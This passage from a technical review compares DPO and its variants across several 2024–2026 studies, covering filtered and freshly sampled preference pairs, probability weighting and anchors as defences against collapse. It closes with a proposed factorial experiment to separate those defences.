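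Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with plain DPO and 19 other preference losses. The pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K's training problems, and the test was accuracy on new GSM8K problems. Each loss had five runs and kept its published default settings. Here is a selection:

| Loss | Difference from plain DPO | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Lead over DPO (points) | p-value |
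|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Adds a supervised loss, drops the reference policy | 53.9% (0.6) | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | Penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability | 53.6% (1.8) | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | Aims for a fixed margin | 52.4% (0.8) | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| cDPO | Smooths the labels | 50.7% (1.9) | +1.0 | 0.49 |
| DPO | – | 49.8% (2.3) | – | – |
| β-DPO | Adapts beta during training | 45.8% (4.3) | −4.0 | 0.11 |
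| SimPO | Averages over tokens, drops the reference policy | 38.2% (2.1) | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, one or two could easily look significant by chance, so Li lowered the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.0026. None of the losses beat DPO by that standard, and SimPO was significantly worse.

This does not show that the losses are equally good, because a loss whose scores varied as much as DPO's would have needed a lead of about six points to pass. The top two losses are also the only two in the table that act directly to keep the chosen response likely, which fits the earlier gains from anchor terms in mathematics. (I take DPOP to be DPO-Positive, although Li's list describes it as preference-weighted.) But SFT on the dataset's own solutions scored 54.4%, so ORPO's lead may come from plain imitation.

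The spread between runs is also hard to interpret. Li reports that for 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five runs ended with the same training loss because a bug had kept the order of the data fixed. Accuracy still varied between those runs, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from training.

The experiment did not test collapse under noise. Li flipped no labels, so cDPO, for example, had no added noise to correct. Li also used default settings instead of tuning each loss, and measured accuracy instead of counting broken outputs.

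Li's results for larger models show how a single accuracy score can hide damage. The 3-billion-parameter model started at 10.7% under a strict scorer, which required a set answer format, and at 62.9% under a lenient one. One DPO run raised the strict score to 16.5% but cut the lenient score by about a third, to 42.9%. SFT had a similar effect, so the damage was not specific to preference training.

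At 7 billion parameters, whether SimPO or DPO does better depends on the scorer. SimPO scored 85.8% to DPO's 83.9% under the strict scorer, but 81.0% to DPO's 85.0% under the lenient one.

### Other benchmarks find differences, mostly below DPO

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) came closer to a fair test by tuning eight losses over the same grid, with at least six values of beta and four learning rates. Four of the losses, including DPO and IPO, are pairwise, so they depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores. The other four are pointwise. They push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately, so they also affect the overall level of the scores.

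On Reddit summaries, models trained with seven of the eight losses beat the dataset's summaries in 90% to 93% of comparisons, and the model trained with the eighth did so in 87%. On Arena-Hard, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 19.0% to 21.5% with the pairwise losses and 13.5% to 17.3% with the pointwise ones. DPO scored 19.0%, and each score was uncertain by about two points, so no loss clearly beat it. The pairwise losses also scored higher than the pointwise ones with Mistral 7B, but the two groups did not clearly differ with the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

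Tuning mattered more than most choices of loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a beta parameter to ASFT, a pointwise loss that originally had none, and its win rate on summaries rose by 43 points.

They also tested ORPO with and without its supervised term, starting from a model that had already been through SFT. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 13.4% with the term and 24.1% without it, the latter close to DPO's 23.4%. An anchor can therefore reduce chat performance, although ORPO ranked first in Li's mathematics test.

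*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) found larger gaps. It gave 17 algorithms equal tuning budgets, with over 3,500 runs in total, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. On summaries, DPO and IPO both won 69% of comparisons with the SFT model. On dialogue, DPO again won 69%, but IPO won only 51%. Each test used 200 prompts, so that gap is too large to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. SLiC won about half its comparisons on both tasks.

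However, their DPO was an online version that collected new pairs during training, so its good results may be partly due to fresh data. On every task, the lowest learning rate they tried for DPO worked best, so an even lower one might have done better.

In one clear case of collapse in this benchmark, a model asked for a summary kept repeating the fragment "increa". Spangher and colleagues warn that some collapsed models earned high rewards, but they do not say which algorithm trained this model or how often such outputs occurred.

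Plain DPO can be a poor choice when the two responses in each pair are nearly identical. *PVminerLLM2* (2026) trained models to extract structured information from patients' own words, using pairs that differed by only a few edits. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SFT alone reached an F1 score of about 77%. Further training with DPO-Positive, which penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability, lowered the score to 72.4%. DPO lowered it to 70.2% and IPO to 54.5%. The paper's own method reached 81.4%, and the fair baseline for that result is the SFT model, which beat the other three methods.

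Changing the data can have a larger effect than changing the loss. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026), IPO, KTO, ORPO and another variant did not consistently beat DPO at writing product reviews. But when the rejected reviews came from a language model instead of other customers, DPO's word overlap with the real reviews fell from 0.360 to 0.332.

### Discarding pairs that the model can beat

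Filtered DPO removes pairs whose chosen response is worse than what the policy can already write. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) first trains a reward model on the preference pairs. At the start of each epoch, the policy writes one new response to every prompt. If the reward model scores the new response above the chosen one, the method permanently removes the pair.

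The filter becomes stricter with every epoch. A chosen response that beats 90% of the model's samples has a 35% chance of passing ten checks in a row, even if the model does not improve. Filtered DPO therefore trains on fewer and fewer pairs, which may itself reduce over-optimisation.

To test the filter, the researchers built a high-quality dataset, in which each chosen response was the best of 16 samples, and a low-quality one, in which it was the better of two. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with Filtered DPO on an equal mixture of the two did about as well as one trained with plain DPO on the high-quality data alone.

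Morimura and colleagues then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue prompts. A quarter of the responses came from the original dataset, and the rest were sampled from the SFT model. Filtering raised the win rate against the SFT model from 54.3% to 62.8% on helpfulness and from 89.1% to 94.4% on harmlessness, averaged over three seeds. These gains are larger than most gains from changing the loss, though in the smaller-model tests they allowed Filtered DPO up to twice as many epochs.

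GPT-4o judged these win rates, and a single reward model supplied all the labels. The researchers flipped none of the labels, so the experiments covered poor responses but not wrong labels. The filter should catch a flipped pair if the chosen response is worse than the model's own writing, but it would miss a flip between two good responses.

Morimura and colleagues argue that such a miss matters little, because a model that learns to avoid one good response still has many others. That is plausible in general chat, but in the earlier refusal experiment, lowering the probability of one acceptable refusal made other refusals less likely too.

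### Fresh pairs from the current model

Pairs newly sampled from the model can reveal drift that doesn't show up in a fixed dataset. In the earlier three-response example, one trained policy gave 97% of its probability to "other", which appeared in no pair. Two new samples from that policy would include "other" at least once 99.9% of the time, and a judge could then mark it as worse than a good response. This works only while the model's responses still vary, because a pair of identical broken answers provides no training signal.

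*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, Direct Nash Optimization. In theory it seeks a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any rival, but in practice it repeats DPO on new pairs. In each round, the model writes five responses per prompt, and GPT-4o scores these and one of its own from 0 to 6. DPO then trains the model on pairs with a large enough score gap, plus some pairs from earlier rounds, using the current model as the new reference policy.

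With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% in three rounds, while DPO on a fixed dataset reached 37.0%. But against an older GPT-4, fixed-data DPO did better than the first two rounds and worse than the third.

The gain may come more from GPT-4o's responses than from fresh sampling. In a separate set of runs, removing those responses lowered the win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, the same as fixed-data DPO. Tsai and colleagues note that a proper test would run DPO on the first round's pairs for the same number of updates, but they did not run one. They do cite other evidence for fresh sampling. Tang and colleagues (2024) found that data quality and coverage alone do not explain its advantage, and Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) found that refreshing the samples every few updates worked about as well as refreshing them continuously.

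Fresh pairs did not keep the outputs short. The average response from a Mistral model grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters, and about 5% of the Llama model's responses reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit. The researchers did not check how many of these were loops. They also removed responses with certain degenerate character sequences before scoring, so the model could not learn from the pairs to avoid those sequences.

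### How large a gap should a pair have?

Tsai and colleagues also varied the smallest gap between scores that a pair needed to enter training. (They call this gap the margin, but it is a reward gap in the terms used here.)

| Minimum gap | Pairs selected | Average score of rejected responses | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
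| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The win rate hardly changed, although the largest gap left only about 1% as many pairs as the smallest. But a stricter threshold also meant fewer updates, much worse rejected responses and a different share of pairs won by GPT-4o, and the effects of these changes could cancel out. For example, fewer updates might leave the model undertrained while clearer labels help it. The result therefore doesn't show that the gap is irrelevant, or that 1,815 very clear pairs are as useful as 148,764 ordinary ones.

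Each setting had only one run, and no run used the full set of pairs. The sweep also used its own code. Its run with a minimum gap of 2 scored 37.7%, while the main ablation run with the same threshold scored 43.9%. That 6.2-point difference is more than twice the sweep's whole range. The choice between two learning rates changed win rates by 5 to 10 points, so a poorly tuned baseline could easily make data selection appear to help when it doesn't.

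### Weighting old pairs by their current probability

Sampling and scoring new responses is expensive. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to get some of the benefit from old data by giving more weight to pairs that the current model might have written. In its simplest form, the weight is

$$w = \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)^{1/|y_w|}\;\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)^{1/|y_l|},$$

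where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. If the average token probabilities (geometric means) are 0.6 and 0.5, the weight is 0.30. For a less familiar pair with averages of 0.3 and 0.2, it is 0.06, so that pair has a fifth of the influence.

Weighting by average token probability should reduce squeezing, which is worst when training pushes down responses that are already unlikely. It does much less to stop a long response from becoming ever less likely. If a 100-token rejected response becomes ten billion times less likely, its average token probability, and therefore the weight, falls by only 21%.

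*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compared WPO with DPO on a model that writes speech as a sequence of tokens. The chosen responses were human recordings and the rejected ones were the model's own speech. The table shows the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong and the change in the human recordings' log-probability per token.

| Training | Word errors, beta 0.1 | Word errors, beta 0.01 | Change in log-probability, beta 0.1 |
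|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.9% | 3.9% | – |
| DPO | 4.6% | 29.8% | −0.35 |
| WPO | 4.8% | 25.6% | −0.30 |
| APO-zero and NCA (pointwise losses) | 3.7–3.8% | 3.7–3.8% | +0.08 and +0.03 |

WPO did not prevent the breakdown at the lower beta, while the two pointwise losses stayed stable. Both scored below DPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat tests, where every loss had a well-chosen beta. A loss that fixes the overall level may therefore be most useful for protecting against bad settings, even if it does not improve the best achievable result. However, the two studies used very different tasks, and Vu and colleagues tried only two values of beta.

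Human recordings were not automatically better data either. Converting them into the model's tokens removed most of their advantage in intelligibility, and DPO made the model slightly worse even at the higher beta.

### Why combined defences are hard to separate

If a model trained with weighting, an anchor and LoRA does not collapse, any one of the three could be responsible, or none. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* used an anchor, LoRA on only 8 of the model's 32 layers, and losses averaged over tokens in every run, so any of these might have helped keep the chosen responses likely.

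Removing one defence at a time can also mislead, because another may prevent the same failure. In the medical experiment by Wang, Bau and Wallace, models with the age bias rarely gave unreadable answers if training included an anchor, chat pairs or both. With neither, over 40% of the answers were unreadable. Removing only one would therefore suggest that neither is very important.

Defences also alter each other's strength. If reward weights multiply the DPO loss by 0.1 on average but don't scale the anchor term, the anchor becomes ten times as strong relative to DPO. LoRA changes how far a given learning rate moves the model, so a LoRA run may look safer only because the model has moved less.

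The medical experiment tested an anchor and extra data separately and together, but every run used LoRA. Li compared losses with and without LoRA at 3 billion parameters. DPO scored 14.4% with full fine-tuning and 16.0% with LoRA, a difference within the variation between seeds. SimPO fell from 10.7% to 6.9% with both methods, so LoRA did not protect it. Neither experiment varied reward weights or flipped labels.

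A small factorial experiment, which tests every combination, could separate the three defences:

- **Training:** Run all eight combinations of weighting on or off, anchor on or off, and LoRA or full fine-tuning. Use flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40%, with five seeds each, for a total of 120 runs. Start from a setting in which plain DPO sometimes collapses, or there will be nothing to prevent.
- **Tuning:** Try the same number of learning rates for each combination, on separate prompts, before the main runs. Plain DPO should get the same chance to stop early as the others.
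- **Comparison:** Save checkpoints often and compare them both after equal numbers of steps and at equal KL divergence from the reference policy. If a defence helps only in the first comparison, it probably works by slowing the model down, and a lower learning rate might do as well.
- **Outcome:** Count looping, empty and unparseable responses on the same 500 prompts, and have a judge score quality separately. Analyse the seeds as the independent units, since 500 answers from one model share the same training run.

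Each defence's average effect would then be estimated from 60 runs with it and 60 without. The design would also show whether an anchor becomes harmful as more of the chosen responses are wrong, and whether reward weights offset that harm. Li's 1.5-billion-parameter runs took at most 27 minutes each on one H100 processor, so training 120 such runs would take no more than 54 processor-hours. Tuning and evaluation would need additional processor time.
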